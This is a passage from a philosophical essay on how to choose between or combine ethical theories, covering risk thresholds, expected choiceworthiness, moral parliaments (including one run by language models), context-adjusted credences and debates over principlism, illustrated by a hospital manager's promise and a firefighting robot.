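or about 15 per cent, so you may not shoot both. You could try to avoid this by judging each shot separately. Then it would be permissible to shoot the skiers with two bullets but not with one that passes through both, which is hard to believe.

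Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch suggest applying the threshold *t* to each person who might be wronged. Neither skier faces more than an 8 per cent risk of being shot while innocent, so on their view you may shoot both, however many bullets you use. Michael Huemer objects that this makes it better to expose many people to a risk just below *t* than one person to a risk just above it. With *t* at 10 per cent, exposing 100 people to a 9 per cent risk of wrongful death would be acceptable, though about nine of them would probably die, while exposing one person to an 11 per cent risk would not. The original problem also recurs if several acts each carry a small risk of wronging the same person.

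The strict deontologist could instead give a breach of duty infinite weight and calculate expected values. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, illustrates why this fails with the example of a doctor who has three cures for a fatal disease. The cures have a 20 per cent, a 1 per cent and a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. The doctor should obviously choose the safest. But any chance of an infinitely bad outcome is itself infinitely bad, so the calculation ranks all three equally. It would also forbid a short drive to buy painkillers, however many friends had headaches, because of the tiny chance of a fatal accident.

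Smith follows Chad Lee-Stronach in letting people ignore very small risks. But many risks can each be small enough to ignore and yet add up to one that isn't. Smith therefore proposes to judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, not how probable it is. Two outcomes that are each too abnormal to worry about don't become normal when considered together, so the problem of adding up doesn't arise in the same way. This is ingenious, but it is less clear what the doctor should say about a reaction that strikes patients purely at random, as a lottery picks winners, because such a reaction might be extremely rare without being abnormal.

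A different repair uses only finite numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units in total, while killing an innocent person costs 1,000. Nobody may then kill an innocent person for certain, whatever the benefit, but someone may run a risk of just under 10 per cent of doing so if enough lives depend on it. The limit has strange effects of its own. Suppose that saving *n* lives is worth

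100*n*/(*n* + 100)

which gets closer and closer to 100 as *n* grows. Saving 1,000 people for certain is worth 90.9 units. A 90 per cent chance of saving a million is worth only 90.0, so a rescuer should choose to save the thousand, even though the gamble would save 900,000 people on average.

### Which problems come from combining theories

The strict deontologist in these cases uses only one theory, so duties under risk can't be a problem only for people who use several. Single theories also have vague boundaries. A consequentialist who counts the suffering of every creature that can feel pain has to decide whether insects do, and a virtue ethicist has to decide when courage becomes recklessness. Neither theory has an exact line, and most people don't consider this a reason to give it up.

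A single theory can also change its verdict suddenly. One more patient can reverse the consequentialist manager's decision by raising *n* − 1 above *c*, the harm from lost trust. But the two options are then nearly equal on her own view, so a miscount does little harm.

Switching theories is peculiar in that one more patient changes which considerations count. When ten patients are waiting, their lives have no weight against the promise, but when an eleventh arrives, all eleven lives have full weight and the promise has none of its own. Strict deontology also has jumps, for example between "I promise" and "I'll do my best", but there the manager has done something different. Here the only change is one more patient, and it is hard to see why that should make the other ten begin to matter.

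The manager could avoid the jump by placing the boundary where breaking the promise and keeping it are equally good. To find that point, she has to measure lives and promises on the same scale. But if she can do that, she can compare *n* with *K* in every case and no longer needs to divide cases between two theories. If she agrees with Ellis that no such scale exists, she still needs the division but can't show that the boundary belongs at ten patients rather than five.

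## Consulting or weighing all the theories instead of choosing one

Someone who can't find a convincing boundary between theories can instead use every theory on every case. She might consult them and then use her own judgment, follow the majority, or weigh them. The hospital manager could do any of these without deciding whether her promise at *n* = 5 belongs to deontology or consequentialism.

### Six ways of looking at a case

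The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *A Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, from Santa Clara University in California, offers six "lenses" and a question to ask with each. With five later patients waiting, the manager might use them like this:

| Lens | Question | What the manager might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Which option best respects everyone's rights? | The first patient has a claim based on her promise |
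| Justice | Which option gives people what they are due? | The later patients need the drug just as much, and only arrived too late |
| Utilitarian | Which option does the most good and the least harm? | Breaking the promise saves four more lives |
| Common good | Which option serves the whole community? | Everyone in the town relies on the hospital's word |
| Virtue | Which option fits the person I want to be? | She wants to be both trustworthy and compassionate |
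| Care | Which option takes account of relationships and feelings? | She knows the first patient and has seen how relieved he was |

In *Conceptual Frameworks*, a guide for technology workers, Vallor, Raicu and Green explain why the common good needs its own lens. They imagine a technology that keeps most people happy but detached from one another, like addicts. A utilitarian who adds up individual happiness might approve of it, even though it would ruin community life.

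In *Introduction to “A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making”*, Kwan, McLean and Raicu accept that the lenses may lead to different answers. They say that the framework is "not an ethics algorithm" and that users have to balance conflicting considerations themselves. This seems reasonable for a teaching aid, but a manager who has used all six lenses still has to decide who gets the drug.

If the manager decided by counting lenses, the result would depend on how finely someone has divided up ethics, which has nothing to do with her patients. Keeping the promise seems right under the rights, common good and care lenses, and breaking it under the justice and utilitarian lenses. The virtue lens is unclear, so keeping it wins by three to two. But some philosophers regard care ethics as a form of virtue ethics, though Vallor and colleagues disagree because care ethics puts special emphasis on relationships.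 If the manager merged the two lenses, she might get a tie.

### Two tests for engineers

In *Methodologies for Case Studies in Engineering Ethics* (2004), C. E. Harris recommends consulting just two theories. His utilitarian test is which option produces the most well-being. His respect-for-persons test, which he associates with Kant, is whether an option respects people's rights and treats them as free and equal agents.

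In one of Harris's examples, a town is thinking of fining a factory a million dollars for foul-smelling fumes that may be causing asthma. The owners say they will close the factory if the town fines them. By Harris's figures, leaving the factory alone has a net benefit of $9.9 million, and imposing the fine has a net loss of $12.05 million. But if the fumes continue, some residents will get sick so that others can keep their jobs. A cost-benefit analysis counts their illness only as an expense, so Harris thinks a complete analysis also needs the respect-for-persons test.

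He says we can be "pretty confident" that a conclusion is right if both tests support it. If the tests conflict, there is no algorithm for deciding between them. He thinks Western societies generally give priority to individual rights unless the harm to individuals is slight and the benefit to society is very great.

If the manager reads that guideline literally when *n* = 1,000, she should keep her promise to the first patient and let the other thousand die, because his death would not be a slight harm. She could avoid this surprising conclusion by describing the patients' rights differently. Harris borrows a ranking from the philosopher Alan Gewirth that puts the right to life above the right not to be deceived or cheated, and the thousand patients might appeal to the higher right. Then the respect-for-persons test could agree with the utilitarian one. So she has to decide which rights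 are at stake before she can find out whether the tests agree, and that decision is most of what a consequentialist and a deontologist would argue about.

Harris defended his method at greater length in a 2009 article, which Milleson (2014) summarises in *The Theory, Practice, and Future of Ethics Education in Science*. Harris admits that neither theory can account for all of common morality, and concludes that common morality has two conflicting strains. He therefore thinks the theories are useful even when they disagree. They help people recognise what a conflict is about, anticipate new conflicts, understand the reasoning behind moral arguments and criticise other people's positions. Milleson thinks the first two benefits are almost the same. All of these would help the manager explain her difficulty to a colleague, but none would resolve it.

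### Gert's and Davis's objections

Bernard Gert, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought that Harris wasn't really using the theories. According to Gert, Harris accepts a theory's answer only if he already agrees with it, and when the theories conflict, he picks the one that matches his own judgment. If Gert is right, Harris learns very little when two theories agree with him. Harris could reply that people sometimes change their minds after applying a test, as a town councillor might after realising who would get asthma.

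Gert (2011), in *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory*, adds that no engineering teacher would teach students a theory he knew to be inadequate. But engineers do teach Euler's formula, knowing that it greatly overestimates the strength of short columns. They also teach the slenderness below which students should stop using it, and Harris offers no comparable limit for either of his theories.

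Gert would replace both with a single, more complicated account of common morality. Someone who is thinking of breaking a moral rule first describes the morally relevant features of the case. She then compares what would happen if everyone knew that breaking the rule in such cases was allowed with what would happen if everyone knew that it was not. The manager would have to estimate how patients would behave if they all knew that hospitals may break such a promise to save five people. Gert accepts that informed, impartial and rational people can disagree about these estimates and how to rank the harms. His theory might therefore permit either choice at *n* = 5.

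Michael Davis, a philosopher at the Illinois Institute of Technology, objects mainly to the time it takes to learn a theory. In his course on moral theory, he spends about twelve classroom hours each on utilitarianism and respect for persons, and his students still have only a rough grasp of either. Harris's textbook covers both in ten pages. In *The Usefulness of Moral Theory in Practical Ethics* (2009), Davis suggests eight quick tests instead. They include asking whether an option does less harm than the alternatives, whether you would want your choice reported in the newspaper, whether you would still approve if you were one of the people it hurt, and what you would become if you often chose this way.

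Davis (2014) later went further in *Professional Ethics without Moral Theory*, calling moral theory "always a waste of time" in a professional ethics course, which typically has about 45 classroom hours. In *Ethical Theories and Teaching Engineering Ethics*, Pritchard and Englehardt take a position between Davis's and Harris's. They would start with problems from engineering practice and introduce theories only if they help.

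Davis doesn't expect his tests always to agree. He compares them to imperfect ways of detecting prostate cancer, a lying witness or water under a field. If every test gives the same result, we can be relatively confident. If they conflict, we can use a more demanding test when there is time, and otherwise we knowingly gamble. He also thinks that four different tests should catch more than two, other things being equal. Whether that is true of ethical theories depends on how reliable they are and whether they go wrong in the same cases.

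### How much a majority is worth

Suppose that in some region theory A gives the correct verdict 90 per cent of the time, while theories B and C each do so only 55 per cent of the time. Every verdict is either "permissible" or "not permissible", and each theory's mistakes are independent of the others'. Someone who follows the majority will be right whenever at least two of the theories are right:

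| Theories that are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.272 |
| A and B only | 0.9 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.223 |
| A and C only | 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.223 |
| B and C only | 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.030 |

This adds up to 0.748, so the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. Someone who always followed A in this region would be right 90 per cent of the time. If she instead misplaces a share *m* of the cases, and follows B or C in those, her chance of being right is

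0.9(1 − *m*) + 0.55*m* = 0.9 − 0.35*m*

which falls to 0.748 when *m* is about 0.43. She therefore does better than the majority unless she misplaces more than about 43 per cent of the cases, provided that the misplaced cases are no harder than the rest. That leaves a lot of room for error, since even someone who picked one of the three theories at random for each case would misplace only 67 per cent.

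These figures favour the piecewise approach, but following the majority has the advantage that nobody needs to know which region a case is in. Suppose that in each of three equally common regions, a different theory is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two are right 55 per cent of the time. Following any one theory everywhere gives the correct verdict in 67 per cent of cases, while following the majority gives it in 75 per cent.

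The majority also does much better when the weaker theories are more reliable. If A is still right 90 per cent of the time, the majority beats A once B and C are each right more than 75 per cent of the time. If B and C are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 93 per cent of the time, which is more often than even a perfect selection rule that follows one theory per case.

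In the original example, assigning votes according to reliability gives the same result as following A alone. When B and C both disagree with A, either A is right (probability 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.182) or they are (0.030). A is therefore right in about 86 per cent of these disputes and should have more votes than B and C together, so A always wins. Anyone who knows the theories' reliability well enough to assign the votes properly also knows which theory to choose.

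The online essay that compares ethical theories to learning algorithms makes the more modest suggestion of keeping several theories and treating disagreement between them as a sign that a case deserves more thought. Disagreement is a useful warning if the theories are all fairly good, but it is mostly noise if some of them are little better than guessing. With one good theory, A, and two poor ones, the three disagree in 71 per cent of cases, and A is right 89 per cent of the time when they disagree, compared with 93 per cent when they agree. If all three theories were right 90 per cent of the time, they would disagree in only 27 per cent of cases, and any one of them would be right 63 per cent of the time when they disagreed, compared with 99.9 per cent when they agreed.

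### Shared mistakes

Theories that make the same mistakes can make both the vote and the warning less reliable. If B and C always give the same verdict, they always form a majority, and the vote is right only 55 per cent of the time. Even if B copies C in only half the cases and the theories are independent in the rest, the vote is right about 65 per cent of the time, which is slightly worse than picking a theory at random.

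The effect is different if B and C share A's mistakes. Suppose B and C are wrong whenever A is, but are otherwise independent and still right 55 per cent of the time overall. The majority is right about as often as before, 76 per cent of the time, but a unanimous verdict is now right only 77 per cent of the time, down from 93 per cent. When the theories disagree, A is always right, so someone who followed A and treated disagreement as a warning would worry in the cases where she was safest.

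There is good reason to expect different ethical theories to lead to the same mistakes, because the same person usually applies them all and brings the same assumptions to each. Vallor and colleagues mention that Aristotle thought justice requires treating equals equally, but unjustly excluded women and non-Greeks from those he counted as equals. Someone with his assumptions could leave the same people out of a calculation of consequences, deny that they have rights, and see nothing unkind in how others treat them. The three theories would then agree, making that person very confident in a wrong conclusion.

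Davis describes another cause, a kind of arms race in which some theorists look for counterexamples and others revise their theories to accommodate them. This is a reason to be somewhat less confident than Harris is when his two tests agree.

A vote among the theories wouldn't settle the manager's decision at *n* = 5, because consequentialism and deontology disagree and virtue ethics gives no clear answer. A vote would also ignore how much is at stake according to each theory. Consequentialism would get one vote whether breaking the promise saves a net four lives, as at *n* = 5, or 999, as at *n* = 1,000.

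### Putting theories on one scale

Weighing the theories is supposed to correct this. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord set out the framework in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The expected choiceworthiness of an act *a* is

EC(*a*) = *c*(*t*₁) × *t*₁(*a*) + *c*(*t*₂) × *t*₂(*a*) + …

where *c*(*t*) is a person's credence in theory *t*, and *t*(*a*) is the act's choiceworthiness according to that theory. She should choose the act with the highest total. With credences of 0.8 in consequentialism and 0.2 in deontology, and a score of −10 for a broken promise, the manager's total for breaking it at *n* = 5 was 1.2, against 0 for keeping it.

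The difficulty is that deontology doesn't fix the size of the −10. If she doubled every number that deontology assigns, its ranking of acts would stay the same, and a deontologist would have no reason to object. But the total for breaking the promise would become 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 = −0.8, so she should now keep it. Her decision depends on how many lives a broken promise is worth, which can't be determined from consequentialism and deontology. Adding their scores requires a common scale, and nobody has a formula for converting one theory's scores into the other's.

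She could try to avoid the problem by scoring the best available option as 1 and the worst as 0 under each theory. With two options, the theory with the higher credence would then always win. She would break the promise at *n* = 2 if her credence in consequentialism were 0.51, but keep it at *n* = 1,000 if her credence were 0.49. The method would ignore the size of the stakes, as voting does.

If she keeps the theories' own numbers, an unlikely theory can dominate the decision, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose she has a credence of only 0.01 in a strict form of deontology in which a broken promise counts as −100,000. At *n* = 1,000, the total for breaking the promise is 0.99 × 999 − 0.01 × 100,000, or about −11, so by this method she should let a thousand people die, even though she is 99 per cent sure that the strict theory is false.

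Toby Ord's moral parliament deals with disagreement between theories by bargaining. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) describes it as an imaginary chamber in which delegates for each theory debate and then vote. The delegates believe the result is decided by "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 40 per cent of the votes has a 40 per cent chance of winning. A minority therefore always has some influence, and the majority has a reason to offer it a compromise rather than risk losing by chance.

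This helps little when the only options are to keep a promise or break it. But the delegates might agree on a future policy, such as warning patients that the hospital will keep its promises of scarce drugs unless more than ten other lives depend on the drugs. The manager would still have to guess what imaginary delegates would agree to, and two managers with the same credences could easily guess differently.

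Ouwerx and colleagues designed a version in which language models play the delegates. Each delegate proposes an answer to a moral question and the others revise it. In their example, twenty people are stranded on an island with little food. The deontologist first proposes equal shares, the utilitarian proposes giving more to those who can do most to help the group survive, and the virtue ethicist proposes giving food to those in need. One of the revised answers is to give everybody some food, put those in need first and use what is left to reward work.

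Other models then score each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each theory, and the system multiplies these scores by the credences and adds the results. This last step is much like expected choiceworthiness, and giving every theory the same range settles the problem of scales. The designers tested only the scoring. They report an error measure 57.3 per cent lower than the baseline's, but the parliament's prompts contained examples and the baseline's didn't, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from having several delegates.

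### Changing the weights to suit the case

Expected choiceworthiness normally uses the same credences in every case. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that this is a mistake, because a theory can be a good guide in one situation and a poor one in another. They propose a compromise between weighing and the piecewise approach, in which every theory counts in every case but counts for less where it is unreliable.

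Their main example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot can fight only one of two fires. One room contains insulin, and many diabetics may die without it if the blockade continues. The other contains an unconscious patient. The robot has one deontological rule, to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, which favors saving the patient. Its utilitarian calculation favors saving the insulin, because it predicts that the blockade will last. But the robot has little time or computing power, and a more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end fairly soon.

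Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the robot's credence in utilitarianism, but only for the left room. The prediction that fighting the fire on the right will save one patient is reliable, so they leave the credences for that act alone. They give each theory a factor between 0 and 1 for each act, multiply it by the original credence, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For the left room, utilitarianism gets a factor of 0.1 and deontology a factor of 1, so the new credence in utilitarianism is

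(0.1 × 0.6)/(0.1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4) = 0.06/0.46 = 0.13

and the credence in deontology rises to 0.87. They also consider a more cautious rule, which uses the smaller of the factor and the original credence before rescaling. That gives 0.2 and 0.8.

The left room scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while the right room scores 0 and 3. With the adjusted credences, the totals are 0.13 for the left room and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the right, so the robot saves the patient. It would also have saved him with the original credences, which give 0.6 and 1.2. The adjustment would change the robot's choice if the right room scored 1 under deontology instead of 3. The robot would then go left with the original credences (0.6 against 0.4) and right with the adjusted ones (0.13 against 0.4).

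Szabo and Modgil don't allow a factor of 0, but a factor very close to 0 almost removes a theory from the decision. The piecewise approach is roughly the extreme case, in which one theory has a factor of 1 and the others have factors close to 0. With factors in between, the manager could reduce her reliance on deontology gradually as *n* rises, instead of dropping it at a boundary.

She would still need to know the factors. Szabo and Modgil suggest lowering them for utilitarianism when an act's distant effects are uncertain, and for rule-based theories when a case is new. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park shouldn't keep out an ambulance. These suggestions are sensible, but the figure of 0.1 is an assumption. The right factor for a theory depends on how reliable the theory is in that kind of case, so someone who can't judge reliability for a selection rule can't judge it to set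 the factors either. Szabo and Modgil say they aren't claiming that people ought to adjust their credences by either of their two rules.

### An act that every theory ranks lower

Szabo and Modgil prove that expected choiceworthiness can violate the weak Pareto principle when a person adjusts the credences separately for each act. Most people who study ways of combining rankings accept this principle. Applied to ethical theories, it requires that if every theory ranks one act below another, the combined ranking does too. Expected choiceworthiness satisfies the principle when the person uses the same credences for every act.

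In their illustration, the robot's two theories are act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, which uses rules where it has them and calculates where it doesn't. The two-level theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but no rule about insulin. Both theories score the left room exactly 1 higher than the right. The original credences are again 0.6 and 0.4. This time every verdict that depends on calculation gets a factor of 0.1, while the two-level theory's rule about the patient keeps a factor of 1.

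| | Credence, left room | Score, left room | Credence, right room | Score, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The credences for the left room don't change, because both theories require calculation there and lose the same proportion of their weight. For the right room, most of the weight moves to the two-level theory, which gives both rooms high scores. The robot therefore goes right, although both theories rank the left room higher. If it used any single set of credences for both rooms, the left room would score exactly 1 higher.

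The theorem applies beyond this example to any way of combining theories that can make an act win, given suitable credences, whenever some theory scores that act higher than some theory, possibly a different one, scores the alternative. Here the two-level theory gives the right room 3, which is higher than the 1 that act utilitarianism gives the left. The theorem also requires that the method for adjusting credences can produce any set of credences, as both of Szabo and Modgil's rules can.

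They don't think this counts against their approach. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Their example is a well-known dispute about admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, but invented figures can illustrate the paradox. Suppose an easy department admits 80 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men, and a hard one admits 30 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men. If 20 women apply to the easy department and 80 to the hard one, the university admits 40 of the 100 women. If 80 men apply to the easy department and 20 to the hard one, it admits 60 of the 100 men. Women do better in each department but worse overall, because more of them applied to the hard one. The theories correspond to the departments, and the credences correspond to the numbers of applicants.

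The comparison correctly explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't justify the robot's choice. Overall admission rates show how many people got in. Someone who wants to know whether a department favours men should compare the men and women who applied to that department, and there the women do better. The robot's question is more like the one about the department. Left is better whether act utilitarianism or two-level utilitarianism is correct, and the robot has no third theory to appeal to, so it chooses an act that it ought to regard as worse whichever theory is true.

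Szabo and Modgil could say that the scores for the left room are unreliable because they depend on a hurried prediction about the blockade. This is a better defence, but it justifies changing the scores, not the credences, because a robot's poor forecasting doesn't make utilitarianism less likely to be true. Suppose that allowing for the blockade's possible end lowers the left room's score from 1 to −0.5 under act utilitarianism and from 4 to 2 under the two-level theory. With the original credences, the left room now gets 0.5 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient, which is the better choice under both theories.

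Using different credences for different acts also makes it harder to compare the theories' scales. Normally, adding the same number to all of a theory's scores makes no difference, because it raises every act's total equally. With separate credences, it can reverse the decision. If two-level utilitarianism scored the rooms 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, the left room would still score 1 higher on that theory, but the totals would be 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, and the robot would go left. So the theories would need a common zero as well as a common unit.

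The manager would have the same trouble at *n* = 5. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.8 in consequentialism, but doubts her estimate of how breaking the promise would affect her patients' trust. She therefore gives consequentialism a factor of 0.1 for that act, which lowers her credence in it to 0.29. If she scores keeping the promise as 0, breaking it gets 0.29 × 4 − 0.71 × 10, or about −6, so she should keep it. But she could equally score breaking it as 0, which makes keeping it 4 worse according to consequentialism and 10 better according to deontology. The factor applies only to breaking the promise, so her credences for keeping it are still 0.8 and 0.2. Keeping it then gets 0.8 × −4 + 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so she should break it.

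She would do better to use the same credences for both acts and account for her doubts in her estimate of the harm. If she thinks the loss of trust would cause four deaths on average, breaking the promise has no net benefit for a consequentialist, and its total is 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 10 = −2. She should then keep her promise, whichever option she scores as 0, though this result still depends on the value of 10.

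## Whether choosing a theory is circular or self-serving

A manager who can't compare lives and promises on one scale may go back to following one theory at a time. Critics object that she can't have a good reason for choosing one theory over another unless she already has a theory of her own, and that in practice she will choose the theory that supports what she already wanted to do.

### The dilemma about the selection rule

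The complaint about reasons takes the form of a dilemma:

1. Anyone who follows different theories in different cases needs a selection rule.
2. The rule either rests on moral reasons or it doesn't.
3. If it does, the rule and the theories it selects make up one complicated moral theory, so she only appears to use several.
4. If it doesn't, the rule is arbitrary.
5. So she either has one theory after all or chooses between theories arbitrarily.

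A mathematician would find step 3 unremarkable. The absolute value of a number *x* is *x* if *x* is zero or more, and −*x* if *x* is negative. This is one function defined by two formulas, and nobody considers that a flaw. The manager's rule could have the same form: keep the promise if *n* is 10 or less, and break it otherwise. She can agree that this is one theory and continue to decide as she did before.

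This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that having pieces is a defect in itself. But being one function is a very easy standard to meet. A manager who followed deontology for patients with surnames from A to M and consequentialism for everyone else would also have one function from cases to verdicts. When philosophers ask whether someone has a single theory, they usually want to know whether a single explanation covers all her verdicts, and that depends on why she uses each theory where she does.

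If she follows duties about promises because doing so has the best results, the explanation is consequentialist throughout, as it was for Hare. She might say instead that a promise gives a patient a claim, while nobody has a special claim on an unspent budget. In that case both claims and well-being matter in her view, which is close to Ross's. Step 3 is right about both versions, but neither is a problem for her. It is a problem for someone who wanted the criterion of rightness itself to change from promises to budgets, because that person has to say the change is a basic moral fact with no further explanation. Every theory has some claim of that kind. A utilitarian, for example, can't show that well-being matters by pointing out that it increases well-being. But "promises are different" is a much more believable basic claim than "ten".

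The consequentialist version has a practical problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* points out that utilitarians like Mill and Hare, who usually follow ordinary rules, mainly have to recognise when those rules would lead them astray. If the manager can do this only by working out the consequences, she has to calculate every time, and the rules save her no effort. She needs a sign that is easier to check, such as the number of lives at stake.

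### Reasons that aren't moral

Step 4 wrongly assumes that a rule without moral reasons behind it must be arbitrary. Someone who knows no medicine can still go by track records when he trusts a cardiologist about his heart and a physiotherapist about his knee, so his choice isn't arbitrary. The manager's reason for following deontology about promises could likewise be evidence that it is more often right about them, rather than a moral principle.

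But the only record she has is her own considered judgments about cases. Her choice therefore still depends on moral reasons, though in the form of judgments and not a theory. A critic will say that relying on those judgments already involves a theory. *Moral Reasoning* supports this with a pair of cases from James Rachels. In one, a greedy cousin finds a boy unconscious in the bath and turns on the tap to drown him. In the other, the water is already running and the cousin just lets him drown. Both seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter. Shelly Kagan replied that a feature can make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another. To apply a lesson from old cases to new ones, people need some idea of how moral features interact, and one could call that idea a theory.

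Tom Beauchamp makes a similar point about casuists in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*. He says the fact that one person will die without another's bone marrow implies nothing about what anyone ought to do without a value premise, such as that people ought to donate marrow to save lives. The manager also needs such a premise to get from "five patients need the drug" to "this is a case for consequentialism".

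I doubt that this rescues the dilemma, because a few assumptions about which cases are alike fall well short of a theory like Kant's or Mill's. They do make her reasoning somewhat circular, since her judgments support the selection rule and the rule then supports more of her judgments. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* responds to the related charge that adjusting principles and judgments to fit each other can't settle which theory to accept, replying that the charge assumes people have some way of choosing that doesn't depend on their judgments. That reply seems right, but a colleague who starts from different judgments and ends up with the opposite rule could give it too.

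### Does judging by results assume consequentialism?

Choosing a theory by its results is circular if "results" means well-being, because the person choosing has already decided what counts as success. If "results" means correct verdicts, a deontologist can use the same standard, since she also thinks there are correct verdicts about promises.

Counting verdicts still involves a moral assumption, which is that every mistake counts equally. Suppose one selection rule is right in 95 cases out of 100, and all five of its mistakes are wrongly broken promises. Another is right in 92, and its eight mistakes are slightly wasteful budgets. The first rule makes fewer mistakes, but a deontologist may prefer the second because she thinks wronging five people is worse than wasting a little money eight times. A consequentialist's preference would depend on how much money was wasted. So the manager needs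 a view about which mistakes are worse, and the theories she is choosing between disagree about that.

A deontologist might also object to breaking a promise to this patient just because the rule is rarely wrong overall. This objection is weaker, because if the rule is the most reliable guide available, its verdict is also her best evidence about what she owes this patient, unless she knows something about the case that the rule leaves out.

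Finally, someone could reject step 1 and decide by judgment without any rule, as Ross did when duties conflicted. Such judgment isn't random, but without a rule it is very hard for other people, or the manager herself, to tell whether she is judging well or just getting her own way.

### Choosing the theory that gives the right answer

The other complaint is that choosing a theory is self-serving. Ethical theories often disagree, so someone free to choose between them can usually find one that supports what she already wants. If people tend to do this, often without noticing, the theory they cite didn't lead them to their conclusion, and citing it gives others little reason to agree.

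The psychologists Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues looked for this tendency in five studies, reported in *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009). They first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should affect whether harming him for a greater good is justified. Of these students, 87 per cent said race was irrelevant, and 87 per cent said the same of nationality. In the first study, students read about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. For half of the students, the man was called Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the others, he was called Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students then rated whether the act was justified and how far they agreed with general statements, such as that innocent people must sometimes die for a greater good.

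| Study | Participants | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: trolley | 88 students | The victim's name and the orchestra | Liberals were more consequentialist when the victim was Chip |
| 1b: lifeboat | 176 students and other adults | Only the name of the injured man thrown overboard | The same |
| 2: trolley | 38 students | Everyone judged both versions, in different orders | Liberals were more consequentialist about both if Chip came first |
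| 3: war | 144 students | Americans killing Iraqi civilians, or Iraqis killing American civilians | Conservatives were more consequentialist when the victims were Iraqi |
| 4: war | 92 students | As in study 3, after a word puzzle about patriotism or multiculturalism | With Iraqi victims, average ratings were 4.17 out of 7 after patriotic words and 3.59 after multicultural ones |

More conservative participants showed no reliable difference in the first three studies, and liberals showed none in study 3. In study 1b, 92 per cent of the adults who weren't students said they would have given the same answers about a man of another race.

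These results support the complaint, but not very strongly. In four of the five studies, the main result was only just statistically significant. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a result that large between 3 and 5 per cent of the time. Study 2 looks weaker still, because its published figures suggest that Uhlmann and colleagues counted 38 people's 76 answers as if they came from 76 people. Each person's two answers were almost identical, so counting people instead of answers would raise that study's figure from 3 per cent to about 13 per cent.

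Study 3 has a different problem: its two versions describe different attackers as well as different victims, so a conservative might sincerely have thought that the American side had the better cause. Study 4 avoids this by comparing people who read the same story, but it relies on word puzzles to change people's attitudes, and many effects of that kind have since failed to replicate. The best support comes from study 1b, which replicated the first result with twice as many people and varied only a name. Even there, the ratings combine verdicts about the case with agreement with general principles, so it isn't clear how much people's principles shifted.

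The piecewise approach could make this bias worse. A student who approved of sacrificing Chip but not Tyrone would have had to admit to being inconsistent. A manager with several theories can say, and may well believe, that one case was about rights and the other about public resources.

### The argument about principlism

Medical ethicists have argued for decades about a real example, the approach in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* groups moral considerations under four principles: respect patients' autonomy, avoid harming them, benefit them, and distribute benefits and burdens justly. Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with another that matters more in the case.

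K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert called this approach "principlism" in 1990, as a criticism. They thought Beauchamp and Childress had taken autonomy from Kant, consequences from Mill, justice from Rawls and the avoidance of harm from Gert himself, without the theories that explained these ideas. A utilitarian who is unsure how to apply the principle of utility can consult utilitarianism, but a doctor whose four principles conflict has no such theory to consult. In *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, Annoni (2026) quotes the critics' claim that the principles "provide a guide only when no guide is needed".

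They called the wider problem "anthology syndrome", after textbooks that present several theories, point out the flaws in each and leave readers to pick one for the case at hand. *Critical Overview of Principlist Theories* (Mallia, 2013) quotes Clouser's summary of the advice: "Just take your choice!" Even one principle can leave too much choice. If a patient refuses treatment for an irrational reason, two doctors can both claim to be respecting autonomy, even though one overrides the refusal, saying it isn't autonomous, and the other accepts it, saying the patient is competent.

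Levine's *applied ethics need not mean applying ethical systems* describes a milder form of the problem, in which technologists discussing the ethics of artificial intelligence apply utilitarianism and deontology to an issue, get conflicting answers, and end with a slide about how hard ethics is. This can also be self-serving, since a speaker who thinks the question has no answer may feel free to go ahead as planned.

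Beauchamp and Childress concede that they have no general ethical theory, and that the principles need more content before they can settle hard cases. But Beauchamp rejects the demand for a single unified theory. He thinks that more than one kind of theory can justify a moral belief, and that no set of rules could anticipate every conflict. He also doubts that his critics do any better, since four of Gert's ten basic rules are almost the same as rules that he and Childress derive from the duty not to harm. This is a good reply, within limits, since Gert's unified theory might not settle the manager's case at *n* = 5 either.

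When principles conflict, Beauchamp and Childress recommend balancing or specifying them. *Compassionate Principlism* repeats their example of balancing, in which a doctor has promised to take her son to the library but a patient needs her to stay late. She asks how urgent the library trip is, whether they could go another day and whether a colleague could take over. The questions are sensible, but the example is easy because little depends on the promise. The manager has asked all the equivalent questions and still can't decide.

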